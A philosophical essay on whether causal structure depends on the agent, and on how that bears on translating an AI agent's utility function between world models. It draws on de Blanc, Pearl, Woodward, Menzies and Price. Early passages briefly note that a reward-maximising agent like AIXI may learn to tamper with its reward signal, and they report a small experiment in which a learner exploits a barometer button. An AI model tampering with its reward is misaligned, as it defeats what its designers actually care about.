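# Does causal structure depend on the agent? Agency and perspectival theories of causation and the translation of values between world models

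## Translating values between world models, and why causes matter

Causal structure is the pattern of what causes what. Falling air pressure causes storms and also makes a barometer's needle drop, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. Most people think this pattern is part of the world, like mass and distance, though some philosophers disagree, at least in part. In 1913, Bertrand Russell doubted that physics needs causes. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended an agency theory, on which A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Price later argued that causation is perspectival, meaning that it depends on the situation of whoever is judging, as who counts as a foreigner does.

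Whether agency and perspectival theories of causation are right matters to a problem about agents that change their minds about what the world is made of. Decision theory describes an agent as having a world model and a utility function. The agent uses its world model, a set of states and the rules linking them, to predict what will happen. Its utility function assigns each state a number that represents how good the state is. When the agent replaces its model with a better one, the utility function still assigns numbers to the old states, and the new model may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

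De Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that uses a classical physics model and aims to keep some region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it no longer knows how good any state is. It needs a value translation, a way to turn a utility function defined on one world model into one defined on another.

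One could avoid the problem by defining the utility function over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same through any change of model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal learning agent, works this way and maximises the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc rejected this option. People who build agents care about what the agent does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to tamper with.

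### Matching two models through the agent's actions

De Blanc's procedure covers finite state models, in which the world is in one of $n$ hidden states. At each step the agent emits a motor symbol (an action). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and produces a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend on the new state. The model consists of an $n \times n$ table of transition probabilities $T^x$ for each action $x$ and a table $A$ of the probabilities of each sensor symbol in each state.

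An agent has a utility function $U$ on its old world model $O_0$ and wants one on its new model $O_1$. It looks for a map $\phi$ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The translated utility function, $U \circ \phi$, gives each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

Everything now turns on the choice of $\phi$. It should depend on the structure of the two models and ignore how anyone has labelled the states, and if the models are nearly the same up to relabelling, $\phi$ should come close to that relabelling. To get this, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, and scores the pair by how well each model can stand in for the other. Take a state of the new model, carry it to the old model with $\phi$, apply action $x$ there, and carry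 the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The outcome should match what the new model predicts for $x$ directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. With $D$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, zero when they are equal), summed over the columns of each table, the quantity to minimise is

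$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(The printed formula has an extra matrix in the sensor terms, and the shapes of the tables then do not fit. The version here follows his prose.)

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither, and wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting points found several local optima. The best of ten runs mapped each end to the corresponding old end, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second (0.503) and the old third (0.496). Applying the agent's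 original goal through this mapping gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, which is the intuitively right result.

The fit is rougher than that result suggests. If the agent starts in the new middle cell and steps right, the new model puts it in the fourth cell with certainty. Going through the old model instead gives that outcome a probability of only about 0.36, with about 0.50 on the right end and 0.14 on staying put. If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the translation would have given the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell a value of 0.496, and nobody has intuitions that confirm or refute those values.

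The sum over $x$ matters most for the rest of the subject because it runs over the agent's own actions. In the corridor, the sensors alone would be enough to match the ends with the ends, so the agent's actual goal would survive without the transition terms. But the cells in between all produce the same sensor readings, and only the effects of stepping left and right distinguish them. Suppose the agent had a single motor command, which returned it to the left end from anywhere. Then every map that sends middle cells to middle cells would score equally well, and the goal of standing in the old third cell could translate into almost anything. The translation can therefore depend on the agent's motors even when the corridor and the goal stay the same. De Blanc treats the sets of motor and sensor symbols as fixed properties of the agent's body and leaves to others the question of what to do when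 they change. He also calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large models.

### Interventions and the barometer

An action in these models is a choice of input. Causal theory has the more general notion of an intervention, written $do(X=x)$, which is a change that sets $X$ to $x$ directly and affects other things only through $X$. For the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a causal model is a collection of mechanisms, one for each variable, any of which can change while the others stay the same. Intervening on $X$ disconnects it from its usual mechanism and holds it at $x$. *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) illustrates this with a barometer sealed in an airtight box and forced to show a particular pressure. For the philosopher James Woodward, whatever intervenes on $X$ must set its value, override its other causes, influence any further effect only through $X$, and be uncorrelated with other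 causes of that effect.

Neither definition mentions an agent. A gust of wind that jams the needle can count as an intervention, and a person who jams the needle while seeding the clouds has not intervened on the needle alone. Both definitions use causal words ("mechanism", "bring about"), so they take causation for granted rather than defining it in noncausal terms. The interventional structure of a situation is the set of facts about what would follow from each possible intervention.

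For the barometer, that structure is asymmetric. Pressure and the barometer reading are correlated, but only pressure influences the other. *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (2018) expresses this as $\Pr[\text{Pressure} \mid do(\text{Barometer}=b)] = \Pr[\text{Pressure}]$, while $\Pr[\text{Barometer} \mid do(\text{Pressure}=p)]$ differs from $\Pr[\text{Barometer}]$.

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a numerical version of the case, in which a dog in Scotland must decide whether to go out in a coat. Pressure is equally likely to be high or low. The barometer matches the pressure with probability 0.9. High pressure brings sun and low pressure brings rain, each with probability 0.9. If the dog sees a high reading, the chance of sun is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. But the barometer has a button that sets it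 to high, and after the dog presses the button, the chance of sun is still 0.5. Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms on this problem with the pressure hidden. In all ten training runs, DQN learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, for an average reward of 2.05. A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for a high reading, for an average reward of 4.15. These were small networks on default settings, and the result is no guide to current systems, but it shows that a learner can make this mistake.

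Ashton's dog could in principle have found out about the button by trying it, but an observer who only watches is worse off. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega 2014) describes an extraterrestrial visitor who does not know whether the weather drives the mercury column or the column drives the weather, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every combination of weather and reading, so when the visitor sees a low reading and then rain, the odds stay even, as they would after any amount of watching. The visitor then sets the column to low by hand, and it rains. If the weather drives the column, setting the column does not affect the weather, and the chance of rain was 1/2. If the column drives the weather, a low reading makes sun more likely (Ortega's example reverses a real barometer), and the chance of rain was only 1/4.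 The probability that the weather drives the column therefore rises to 2/3.

According to *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026), it is a standard result of causal inference that a model that only predicts observed transitions does not determine how the system would evolve under other actions, unless further assumptions or interventions are added.

### Two ways to sort histories into states

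A state, on one influential view, is just a class of histories that an agent has no reason to tell apart. Which histories belong together depends on what the agent wants the state for. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, give both of the definitions needed here. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories, complete records of what has happened up to now. They belong to the same predictive state if they give the same predictions about what will be observed:

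$$h \sim h' \iff \Pr(\text{future} \mid h) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid h').$$

For a system that takes inputs, the comparison holds the future inputs fixed and looks at the outputs. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, use this relation for an agent and its environment, where the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations. Let $R$ be the agent's action repertoire, the set of actions that this particular agent can take. Two histories belong to the same interventional state if they give the same predictions under every action in $R$:

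$$h \sim_R h' \iff \Pr(\text{observations} \mid do(a), h) = \Pr(\text{observations} \mid do(a), h') \ \text{ for every sequence } a \text{ of actions in } R.$$

Barnett and Crutchfield write an ordinary conditional probability where this has $do(a)$. The two agree when the actions come from outside the system and nothing hidden influences both the actions and the observations. (In this literature both kinds of class go by the name "causal states", although the predictive definition involves no causes.)

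Ortega's two hypotheses show how predictive and interventional states can differ. Suppose one house has an ordinary barometer, another has a barometer wired to a weather machine so that its reading drives the local weather, and the statistics in the two houses match. An agent's history includes the address. As long as nobody touches the instruments, a history from the first house and one from the second yield the same forecasts, so they belong to one predictive state. They belong to two interventional states if the agent can set the barometer's column by hand, and to one if it cannot.

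Interventional descriptions are not always finer than observational ones. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, sort the possible values of a cause, whereas the definitions above sort histories. Their running example is a set of images shown to a population of neurons. They put two images in the same observational class if the neural responses that go with them have the same probabilities, and in the same causal class if *setting* the image to either one, without directly affecting anything else, would have the same effect. They prove that in general the causal classes are unions of observational ones. The barometer fits this result. High and low readings go with different weather, so they are in different observational classes, but forcing the needle to either reading doesn't change the weather, so they are in the same causal class with respect to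 weather. Interventional sorting drops distinctions that come from a common cause and adds distinctions that only acting would reveal.

Some values depend on the added distinctions. Suppose someone thinks it good that people control the temperature of their own rooms. In one flat, the tenant turns the dial to 20 degrees and the heating responds. In another, the dial connects to nothing, and the heating follows a schedule set by a landlord who has predicted the tenant's habits perfectly. The record of dial positions and temperatures is the same in both flats, but they differ in what would have happened if the tenant had turned the dial to 16. A utility function defined on predictive states has to assign both flats the same utility. So does any translation of values that passes through predictive states on its way to the new model, whatever the old utility function assigned. The same problem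 arises if someone cares that a fire alarm responds to fires, or that a patient's consent decided whether an operation went ahead, but not if they care only that the room is warm.

### The argument against a canonical target

Interventional structure therefore seems like a natural basis for translating values. A designer would find the interventional structure that the old values refer to, find the same structure in the new model, and transfer the numbers to it. Ideally, this would give a canonical target for the translation, meaning a description of the world that depends only on the world and the old values. If such a target exists, it provides a standard for judging the translations of two designers who start from the same world and values but reach different results. Otherwise, the translation depends partly on the designers or on the machines they happened to build.

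The threat to this hope takes four lines.

1. A canonical target must be observer-independent, that is, the same whoever builds the model.
2. The proposed target is interventional structure.
3. Interventional structure varies with the agent.
4. So the proposed target is not canonical.

The argument is valid, and nearly all the dispute is about its premise that interventional structure varies with the agent. The agency theory supports this premise because it explains causes as means that an agent could use. Russell's doubts about causation also support it, because if the laws of physics do not determine which events cause which, something else must. The agent-free definitions of Pearl and Woodward count against it, as do theorems about natural latents, which are summaries of the data that different agents must share under certain conditions.

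"Varies with the agent" covers three quite different claims, though, and they do different damage to a translated utility function.

*Existence* is the question of whether any interventional structure exists apart from agents. If none does, the part of the old utility function that concerns who controls the heating refers to nothing in the new model until the designer adds some agent's means and ends. Without them, the designer has only predictive states to work with and must assign the two flats the same utility. Values about outcomes would survive the translation, but values about control, responsibility and influence would either be lost or become relative to whoever did the translating.

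Two modellers can disagree about the *direction* of causation while agreeing on every correlation and agreeing that there is some causal influence. One draws the arrow from the dial to the heating, and the other draws it from the heating to the dial. If both are right from their own perspectives, the value placed on the tenant's control applies under one description but not the other, and adjusting the numbers won't reconcile them. A utility function that only counts storms is less directly affected, since storms are equally bad under both descriptions. But the modellers will still disagree about what to do, because one of them expects to prevent storms by holding up the barometer needle.

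The *grain* of the structure, meaning how finely it divides states, can depend on the agent. Baltieri and colleagues describe an environment with one hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with the toss of a fair coin, the other holds it unchanged, and after each action the agent sees a noisy reading of the bit. An agent that can hold the bit indefinitely can collect ever more evidence about it, and since each degree of confidence yields different forecasts, the environment has infinitely many interventional states. If the same environment is coupled to a simple controller that never holds more than twice before resetting, five states are enough, plus one that the construction adds for actions the controller never takes.

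Translating a utility function into a coarser world model gives a single compromise value to situations that the old values told apart, as happened with the new middle cell of the corridor, which got 0.496. If the new model is finer than the old one, something other than the old utility function has to supply values for the new distinctions. Adding actions to an agent's repertoire can split interventional states but can never merge them, so an agent that can do everything another can do, and more, can recover the other's states by ignoring some of its own distinctions. When each agent can do something the other cannot, there is no such guarantee, and each may make distinctions that the other doesn't need.

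## Conceptual analysis: causes as means available to agents

The agency theory supports the premise that interventional structure varies with the agent. Its defenders base the theory on what people mean when they call one thing a cause of another, and they conclude that this meaning involves an agent.

In 1929 Frank Ramsey, in *General Propositions and Causality*, described laws of nature as rules for judging. Someone who accepts the law that all Fs are Gs is ready to regard the next F she meets as a G. He also tied the difference between past and future to decision: the past is what we can know about without knowing what we now intend to do. Ramsey called his account of causal judgement a "psychological analysis". Price explains in an *Epilogue* on Ramsey's pragmatism that Ramsey thought it was a mistake to look for a metaphysical account of what causation itself is.

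Van Aken (2018), in *Causal Interactionism*, recounts how in 1940 R. G. Collingwood distinguished three senses of "cause": a historical sense, a practical sense that belongs to medicine and engineering, and a theoretical sense, on which causes are powers in nature independent of us. He thought the theoretical sense was nonsense. In the practical sense, a cause is something an agent can use to produce or prevent a result, so it is relative to the agent. In Collingwood's example, a car skids on a bend and overturns. The driver says the cause was cornering too fast, the county surveyor blames the road, and the manufacturer blames the car's design.

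This relativity is mild. The driver, the surveyor and the manufacturer can agree on the interventional structure, including what would have happened with a slower car, a better road or a different design. They differ over which condition to single out as the cause, and each picks one that he can change. *The Agency Theory of Causality, Anthropomorphism, and Simultaneity* (Buzzoni 2014) makes the same point about a camper who blames a damp match and not the chemistry of its head. Interests determine which condition the camper blames, but they cannot change the laws that connect dampness and combustion. A value translation that carries over the whole structure therefore loses nothing here, unless the old utility function depends on which condition counts as *the* cause, as it might if it gave weight to blame.

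Douglas Gasking's *Causation and Recipes* (1955) explains the direction of causation by the techniques agents have. Iron glows as soon as it is hot enough, so timing doesn't show whether the heat causes the glow or the glow causes the heat. Gasking argued that people can make iron glow by using general techniques for heating things, but have no general technique for making things glow that would heat the iron. Taken literally, this makes the direction of causation depend on what agents can do.

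Georg Henrik von Wright argued that to support a claim that a system is closed, one needs an agent outside it who can put it into its initial state when that state would not otherwise have come about. He held that the *concept* of causation presupposes the concept of freedom, because people grasp cause and effect only through the idea of doing things, but he thought it misleading to say that causation itself presupposes freedom. According to *On The Foundations Of Agency-Manipulability Theories Of Causation*, treating Collingwood, Gasking and von Wright as forefathers of the agency theory misreads them and leads to confusion between questions about knowledge, about method and about what causation is.

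### Agent probabilities

Menzies and Price gave the idea of a cause as an effective means a precise form in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). An effective means raises the probability of its end, but the probabilities have to be of a special kind, which they call agent probabilities. The agent probability of B given A is the probability that B would have if the agent chose to bring A about, where the free choice is the start of A's history. A causes B when

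$$P_{\text{agent}}(B \mid A) > P_{\text{agent}}(B \mid \neg A),$$

that is, when B would be more probable if one chose A than if one chose not-A.

The restriction to choices removes spurious correlations. In Ashton's barometer problem, sun is more likely after a high reading than after a low one, so a theory that counted anything that raises the probability of sun as a cause would count the reading as one. But when an agent chooses the reading, the agent probability of sun is the same for high and low readings, so the reading is not a cause. Air pressure is a cause, because an agent that could choose high pressure would make sun more likely.

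An agent probability looks a lot like a probability under $do(X=x)$, and in this example the two agree. But Pearl and Woodward use causal words to explain what an intervention is, whereas Menzies and Price hoped to avoid such words by relying on free choice, which everyone knows at first hand, to disconnect the needle from the air.

Freedom doesn't guarantee this disconnection, as Woodward explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Suppose an experimenter looks up the true air pressure and then freely sets the needle to match it. With Ashton's numbers, sun now follows a high setting with probability 0.9 and a low setting with probability 0.1, so the needle passes the test although it has no influence on the weather. Requiring that the choice be uncorrelated with other causes, such as the pressure, would rule out this case, but not one in which an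 experimenter freely gives patients a useless drug. Getting the treatment cheers the patients up and they recover faster, so taking the drug is still correlated with recovery when the experimenter acts freely.

To exclude the drug, one has to say that the choice may affect recovery only by way of the drug. This is Woodward's definition of an intervention, which itself uses causal terms. Strandin's *Taking Control* (2020) assesses five manipulation theories, from Collingwood's to Woodward's, and concludes similarly that the older theories, in their usual form, fail to give a sufficient condition for causation, and that strengthening the condition makes them viciously circular.

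Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, agrees with Woodward that not every free action is an intervention, but he thinks the agency theory can accommodate this. He borrows an example from Wilfrid Sellars, in which John, who sells ties, learns that his shop's lighting makes some of them look the wrong colour and learns to correct for it. An agent could likewise begin by treating whatever follows its free acts as their effect, and later learn to allow for placebos. This plausibly explains how people come to make good causal judgements, but it doesn't settle what standard the corrections move towards. Woodward takes the standard to be a relation that was there all along, whereas Price thinks it arises from a practice among creatures who share a situation. On Price's view, creatures in another situation might correct their judgements towards something else.

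### Four objections and the comparison with colour

Menzies and Price consider four standard objections to agency theories and reply to each by comparing causation to colour. On one familiar account, an object is red if and only if it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions. That makes red a secondary quality, one whose concept involves a human response, unlike a primary quality such as shape. Menzies and Price propose that causation is also a secondary quality, with acting playing the role that seeing plays for colour.

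One objection is that the theory confuses how we find out about causes with what causes are. Experiments are excellent evidence about causes, but thermometers are excellent evidence about temperature and aren't part of its definition. Menzies and Price reply that looking is both how we find out about colours and part of what it is to be red, and that there is no confusion in saying so. This answers the charge of confusion but doesn't show that causation is more like redness than like temperature. Strandin defends the view that it is more like temperature. On his view, part of Woodward's theory explains why we learn more by manipulating things than by watching them, but manipulation has no place in an account of what causation is or what causal claims mean.

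The circularity objection is that "bringing about" is itself a causal notion, so the analysis uses what it should explain. Menzies and Price reply that people can learn this notion from examples, just as a child learns what it is for something to look red from samples of red things, without a definition. From an early age, we all have direct experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, and this gives us the notion of bringing something about before we have any general notion of cause. Woodward objected that people don't derive the concept of a cause from experience alone, since built-in neural mechanisms and the learning of practical skills contribute a great deal. Price answers that he and Menzies meant "experience" in the sense of having done something, as when a school asks job applicants for teaching experience.

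Price now prefers a reply that drops the definition. He imagines a theorist explaining how early humans came to talk about causes. The theorist may use causal terms to describe what those humans did, as long as the humans didn't need such terms to do it. They had to be agents but didn't have to think of themselves that way.

He also concedes that neither reply would satisfy someone who asks what a world must contain for causation to exist in it. Answering "agents" would be like saying that bricks have to be made from a special kind of brick. The concession weakens the threat to the existence of interventional structure, because an agent bringing something about is already a case of causation, which makes it awkward to claim that agents bring causation into a world that otherwise lacks it. So the agency theory can't by itself show that, in a building with no agents, nothing makes the fire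 alarm respond to fires.

The objection from unmanipulable causes is that some causes are things nobody can bring about. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but no one can push a continental plate. The obvious answer is that if someone *could* push the plates, they could bring about earthquakes. Menzies and Price reject this answer because the presence of such an agent might change the situation. The problem is familiar from the example of a fragile glass that would not break if struck, because a sorcerer stands ready to harden it. Woodward also objects to the obvious answer, because we often cannot imagine any such manipulation. The very early universe, for example, was too hot for atoms, let alone agents.

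Menzies and Price instead appeal to resemblance. They say that when an agent can bring about one event by means of another, this is because of intrinsic features of the situation that are not themselves causal. If another situation has similar features, we infer that the events in it are also causally related, even if no one can manipulate them. For example, seismologists can manipulate simulations of moving plates that resemble the real plates in the essential respects, so we can say that friction caused the earthquake.

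The last objection is that the theory makes causation depend on humans, so that there would have been no causes without us, or different ones if we had been different. Menzies and Price reply that sunsets were red before anything had eyes, even if red is a secondary quality. When we talk about ancient sunsets, we apply the standards of observers as they actually are, not those of observers at the time. Philosophers call this rigidifying. In the same way, we apply the standards of actual agents when we say that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs.

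David Lewis discussed this move, which fixes the word "good" on our actual dispositions, for theories on which the good is whatever we are disposed to value. He thought it made the worry harder to express without making it go away. If our dispositions had been different, people using the word "good" just as we do would have used it for other things. Fixing the word on our actual dispositions only stops us from saying that those other things would have been good.

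Rigidifying works better as an answer to a designer who has to translate values than as an answer to Lewis. A canonical target may depend on the old values. If "control" in the old utility function means control by the old agent's standards, then everyone who translates that function should use those standards, whatever their own powers, and will get the same result. But this works only if the old values determine whose standards apply. In de Blanc's corridor, the goal of standing at the right end includes nothing about the agent's motors. If a designer has to add the old agent's repertoire, the world and the old values alone no longer fix the target.

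### Would agents with different powers find the same causes?

Menzies and Price also reply to the charge that their theory is centred on humans, and their reply bears directly on grain. They think it is much harder to imagine agents that sort causes differently from us than creatures that sort colours differently, because agents reason by analogy from what they can do to what they can't. They conclude that agents with different capacities will "envisage the same range of possible causal relations". The only exceptions would be beings with no power to act at all, such as the philosopher Michael Dummett's intelligent trees.

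The definition of interventional states compares histories under the changes in the agent's repertoire $R$, so these states depend on $R$. If Menzies and Price are right, this definition is too narrow. It should use a larger set, $\bar{R}$ (not their notation), that contains every change the agent can recognise as relevantly like a change it can make. Agents with different repertoires could then share the same $\bar{R}$ and hence the same interventional states, and most of the threat from differences in grain would disappear.

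All of this depends on what "relevantly like" means. Easy cases pose no problem. Someone who has rolled small boulders downhill and someone who has a bulldozer will agree on what a large boulder would do to the shed at the bottom. Woodward's most damaging objection is that small models of natural processes often fail to scale up, because processes that the model leaves out become important at larger sizes. Imagine an agent no bigger than a pond skater. It has found that water holds up whatever it lays on the surface, and it concludes that water would hold up a horse. To see why the analogy fails, it would have to know that surface tension matters less as things get bigger. It would therefore need to know which processes are at work in the two cases, and that is causal knowledge.

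This leaves Menzies and Price with a problem whichever kind of resemblance they mean. If they mean resemblance in shape, material and other noncausal respects, agents that start from different experiences may extrapolate differently and need not arrive at the same $\bar{R}$. If they mean resemblance in the processes at work, agents that reason well will converge, but on a causal structure that the analysis takes for granted. That would count against the agency theory as a definition but help with value translation, because a structure that agents with very different powers reach by getting the processes right is a strong candidate for a canonical target.

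Price replies that Woodward is in the same position. Everyone believes that there are causes inside the sun, where no one will ever intervene, and needs some principle for extending causal claims that far. Menzies and Price can use the same principle, whether it relies on noncausal similarities or on something like the symmetries of physics, such as the fact that moving an experiment to another place makes no difference. This is a fair answer to how anyone knows about the inside of the sun, but it doesn't successfully defend the definition, because Woodward never promised to explain causal similarity in noncausal terms. Symmetries also don't help the pond skater, because enlarging an experiment, unlike moving it, often makes a difference to the laws that govern it.

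Buzzoni gives a better defence of analogy. He argues that every experiment uses a simplified stand-in for part of the world, so the step from a laboratory to a galaxy differs only in degree from the step from a laboratory to the street outside. If the galaxy doesn't behave like the model, scientists look for a disturbance or an overlooked similarity, and they revise the model. We can't touch a star, but we can pass its light through a spectroscope. He applies the same reasoning to other creatures. Bats find their way by echoes and we don't, but we can build sonar, which relies on the same causal processes. He concludes that any being with a body and the capacity to reason would have the same concept of a cause as we do, although it could discover different causal processes.

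That last clause concedes much of what is at issue about grain. Two agents can have the same concept, and even be converging on the same complete account of the world, while their current models divide it differently. Analogy closes the gap only when the agent has something to reason from. In the house with the barometer wired to a weather machine, it may have nothing. If the agent can see the wires and has handled wires before, it can work out that this barometer is unusual without touching it. If the mechanism is sealed in the wall and the statistics match those of the ordinary house, analogy will wrongly lead it to treat the two houses alike. The corridor agent whose single motor command returns it to the left end is even worse off. Unlike Dummett's trees, it is an agent, but its one action gives it nothing from which to imagine a step to the right. Menzies and Price say that differences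 "of mere degree" in our powers don't matter, but the corridor agent differs from its neighbours in the kinds of things it can do.

An agent also has to be disposed to reason in this way, and Woodward usefully distinguishes three kinds of agent. An egocentric agent learns only that its own manipulations have regular effects. An agent with an "agent causal viewpoint" also understands that the same relationship can hold when others act, and one with a "fully causal viewpoint" understands that it can hold in nature without any agents. Price regards this distinction as a clear advance on the 1993 paper. De Blanc's matching procedure works at the egocentric level, since it cannot represent a change that someone else could make. Even if Menzies and Price were right about reasonable agents, a translation of that kind would still be limited by the agent's repertoire of actions.

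The claim about analogy therefore removes some of the threat from grain. It works well for agents whose powers differ in strength and whose experience overlaps, which probably covers most differences between humans, but much less well for agents that have different kinds of contact with the world. Price has since given up the claim that only the trees are exceptions, because he thinks agents with the opposite orientation in time would see causation running the other way.

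### Woodward's criticisms and what the theory is for

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward agrees with the agency theory that our notion of causality developed because we can sometimes manipulate one thing by manipulating another. But he denies that human action is logically special. When a human act counts as an intervention, it does so because of its causal characteristics. He holds that the relationship that lets us manipulate Y by manipulating X would exist even if we couldn't manipulate X, had other beliefs, or didn't exist. The alternative, he says, is a kind of magic, in which our abilities and interests bring means-end connections into existence.

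He also argues from evolution. Animals spend effort distinguishing causes from correlations. If the world contained only correlations and we projected the distinction onto it, that effort would seem wasted.

Price has a good answer to this, which compares "cause" with "here". No map of the world marks "here", but a walker with a perfect map is still lost until she knows where on it she is. John Perry and other philosophers have shown that creatures who must act from a particular place can't do without such words. A concept can be worth having because it depends on the user's situation, and "cause" may be such a concept for creatures that act. The answer shows that natural selection could have produced a concept of this kind, but not that "cause" is one, since selection would also favour a concept that tracked an independent relation useful to agents.

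Price replies to the charge of magic that his project is philosophical anthropology, which explains why creatures in our situation came to speak and think in causal terms, and not an account of what causation is. Within that project, one can regard human action as one kind of causal transaction among others, as Woodward does, and say that there would have been causes without us. Price now thinks that the 1993 paper was partly a compromise with Menzies, who was more of a realist, and that it looked too much like metaphysics.

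The reply protects the theory but makes it less useful for arguing that interventional structure varies with the agent. An explanation of why people talk about causes is compatible with Woodward's view that their talk picks out something independent of them. Similarly, a full explanation of why humans have words for edible plants would refer to human digestion, but the plants would still exist independently of us. To threaten a canonical target, one needs the additional claim that competent users in different situations would pick out different structures without any of them being mistaken. Price makes that claim, but his account of how the concept arose doesn't entail it. Buzzoni rejects the claim. He agrees that agents in different situations will make different judgements about what could be manipulated, but argues that it doesn't follow that there is no objective sense in which some of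 them are right.

Van Aken thinks that Woodward and Price are closer than they seem. On his reading, both deny that causal relations are objective in an absolute sense but accept that they are objective relative to a framework that people bring to a situation. If so, translators who share a framework have a common standard, but those with different frameworks need a reason to prefer one framework over another, which they may or may not find in the world and the old values.

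### Particular events

An agency theory meant to describe how people use the word "cause" has to match their use, and claims about particular events are a problem for such a theory. Price has never stated an exact rule, but the natural one is that people will agree that A is a cause of B if and only if they think B is more probable supposing they bring A about than supposing they don't.

On a simple agency rule, one event causes another if an onlooker who supposed that she was about to bring about the first would think the second more probable. Suppose that Suzy throws a stone at a bottle and it shatters. Everyone who saw it will say that her throw caused the shattering, but the throw is over, so no onlooker can suppose that she is about to bring it about. Perhaps the rule should refer instead to what the onlooker would have thought just before the throw. But suppose that Billy, who never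 misses, throws a stone at the same moment. Suzy throws slightly harder, so her stone breaks the bottle and Billy's passes through the falling glass. The bottle would have broken even if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw did not make the shattering more probable, and the revised rule wrongly implies that it was not a cause.

If the rule applies to types of event rather than particular events, its result depends on which type is used. People think that throwing stones at bottles makes it more likely that bottles will shatter, and Suzy's and Billy's throws were both events of that type, so both count as causes. A narrower type, such as throws in which the stone hits the bottle, includes only Suzy's. But the onlooker also has the belief about throws in general, so the rule needs a way to choose the type for a given event. It is hard to see how to choose without already knowing which throw broke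 the bottle.

The problem is an old one for theories that define causes as events that raise probabilities or make a difference, and Woodward's approach also needs more than its basic definition to handle it. For the agency theory, it means that the usefulness of causes as means doesn't account for everything people say about causes. For value translation, it means that some values depend on more than facts about effective means. A utility function might count it as bad that Suzy broke the bottle, which depends on whose stone got there first. Another might count it as good that a patient's consent led to an operation, and not an order that arrived a minute later. Such facts don't appear to vary with anyone's powers. Suzy, Billy and an onlooker who can't throw will agree about whose stone hit the bottle. But a new model whose states record only which actions would be effective might leave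 these facts out.

### From the concept to the structure

Agency theorists have made a good case that people learn about causes by acting, and experiments on children and animals bear on the same question. But that case doesn't settle whether "cause" is relative to the agent, like "heavy", or not, like "weighs ten kilograms". Children learn both of these concepts by lifting things. "Heavy" varies with the lifter, since a suitcase that is heavy for a child isn't heavy for a porter, while the child and the porter can agree on its weight in kilograms once they have scales. Because both concepts come from lifting things, studying how children acquire them wouldn't show which one is relative.

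Two agents would settle whether causal structure depends on the agent if they both knew how to use the concept of cause, agreed on all the non-causal facts, and still applied the concept differently without either being wrong. Conceptual analysis can help by showing which features of an agent's situation affect how the concept applies. Collingwood's driver and surveyor differ in what they can change, but this affects only which condition each calls the cause. Menzies and Price looked for a feature that would affect more than this and found only the difference between acting and not acting at all. But conceptual analysis can't establish that they looked hard enough, or whether agents that differ in a feature that matters exist or are even physically possible.

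Conceptual analysis is better suited to the values themselves, because people express many of their values in causal concepts. If someone wants tenants to control their own heating, the concept of control determines which facts matter to that person, and a translation that drops any of those facts changes the value. This holds even if control turns out to be relative to an agent's powers, but a faithful translation must then preserve the tenants' powers too.

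## Thought experiments: agents with a different standpoint

Nobody has met two competent agents who agree on every non-causal fact but disagree about causes, so philosophers have had to imagine them. Price (2005) did this systematically in *Causal Perspectivalism*. He argued that causal concepts depend on the user's situation in a way that users don't notice, and he described that situation abstractly, as the standpoint of an agent deciding what to do. His description specifies what the agent takes as known, as fixed and as open to her choice, so we can vary one of these at a time and see whether causal structure changes with it.

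### The deliberator's template

Price divides all matters of fact into two groups, from the point of view of someone deciding what to do. Options are the things she thinks she can make true by deciding. Some are direct options, which she controls immediately, and the rest are indirect options, which she can achieve by choosing suitably among the direct ones. Everything else is a fixture. The fixtures include whatever she already knows and, more broadly, whatever she could in principle find out before she chooses:

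$$\text{known} \subseteq \text{knowable} \subseteq \text{fixtures}, \qquad \text{fixtures} \cap \text{options} = \varnothing.$$

For the tenant with the working heating dial, the position of the dial is a direct option, and the temperature of the room in an hour is an indirect one. Whether she left the window open last night is a fixture, and she could go and check. What her upstairs neighbour will do this evening is also a fixture, since she doesn't think it is up to her, but she may have no way of finding out.

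Price argues that a deliberator can't know in advance something that is open to her choice, because it would have to be both an input to her deliberation and its result. Suppose the tenant claims to know that the dial will be at 20 in a minute. If she reasons from that claim, she has nothing left to decide. If she thinks she could still set the dial to 16, she thinks she could make the claim false, so she can't rely on it until she has decided. In Price's words, "Control trumps a claim to knowledge". This limits only what she can take herself to know while deliberating, and her landlord may know exactly where she will put the dial.

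The template doesn't refer to past or future, and "before she chooses" means before in the agent's own experience. Whether the past or the future belongs among the fixtures depends on what agents can find out. People have memories and records of the past, so the past is knowable in principle and belongs among the fixtures, and their options lie in the future.

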